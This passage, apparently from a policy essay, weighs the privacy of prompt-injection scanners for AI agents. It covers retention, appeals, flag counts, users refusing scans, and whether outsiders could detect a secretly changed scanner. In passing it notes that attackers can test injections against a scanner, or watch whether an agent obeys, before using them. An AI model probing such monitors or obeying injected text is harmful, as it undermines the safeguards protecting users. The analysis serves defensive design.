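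Some of the other rules conflict with each other or with security. An appeal requires a record of the flagged text, which a zero-retention system deletes. The provider could solve this by leaving the only copy on the user's device and letting the user decide whether to submit it. Quickly notifying users of each flag helps an attacker who is testing an attack before using it, though the attacker can often learn the same thing by watching whether the agent obeys.

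Keeping verdicts from investigators would also make it harder to catch attackers who test their injections against the scanner before using them. As a compromise, the provider could count flags per account, delete the counts daily, and tell investigators only about accounts with more flags than ordinary use could plausibly produce. An ordinary user whose bank's messages set off the scanner would stay well below a sensible threshold.

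A right to refuse the scan is easiest to justify when the user bears the risk. An employer might reasonably insist on scanning if an agent has access to its customers' data, and the case for refusal would be even weaker if a worm were spreading. Letting users choose another scanner is milder than letting them refuse, and an injection that got past one scanner would no longer work on everyone.

### Would anyone notice a change?

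Critics worry most that a provider will secretly change what its scanner looks for, or that a government will order it to. Deleting text after it is scanned protects it from such a change, but doesn't protect text scanned after the change, so the next table covers past and future text separately.

| Design | Old records a government could obtain | Could outsiders detect a new purpose? |
|---|---|---|
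| Local scanner that reports nothing | None from the provider's scan | Often: researchers can examine updates and watch for new network traffic |
| Protected hardware with a public log | None, if it works as designed | Often for new code; much less for a private model or a physical attack |
| Ordinary server that deletes everything | None | No |
| Ordinary server that keeps totals | Totals | No |
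| Zero-retention contract | Whatever the exceptions cover | No, unless an auditor or employee finds out |
| Action checks on a server | Logged actions, if the provider keeps them | No |
| Published rules with outside audits | Depends on what the provider keeps | Sometimes, if the auditor has enough access and may speak |

With the designs marked "no", the provider only promises restraint. That promise has some value, because a company that breaks a contract can be sued and employees may reveal the breach. Users can also monitor the written terms. ConductAtlas, for example, recorded a change in July 2026 that named abuse identification as a reason for OpenAI's 30-day retention. But tracking the terms reveals only the changes a company writes down. As Apple pointed out when it introduced its own system, researchers generally can't verify a cloud company's claim that it doesn't log certain data.

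With protected hardware, researchers should pay most attention to what can leave the server. If Meta secretly retrained a classifier to recognise talk of a protest, the log would show only a new fingerprint. To find out who had been talking, Meta would also have to get the classifier's verdicts off the server. Researchers can inspect the rules that decide which log messages may leave, because those rules are part of the software open to inspection. Changing them would leave evidence even if a government had forbidden Meta to mention the change.

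The evidence might arrive late, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release, and Meta may hold back some security fixes for about as long. A government that needed only a month of data could collect it before anyone had examined the code.

A government could also order a change to the software on the phone. Apple writes the software that checks its servers, and Meta writes the app that checks Meta's, so either company could be ordered to issue an update that skips the check. Researchers would have a good chance of finding such an update if it went to everyone, but they would probably never see one sent to a single person's phone, unless the phone accepted only updates that the company had published for all its users.
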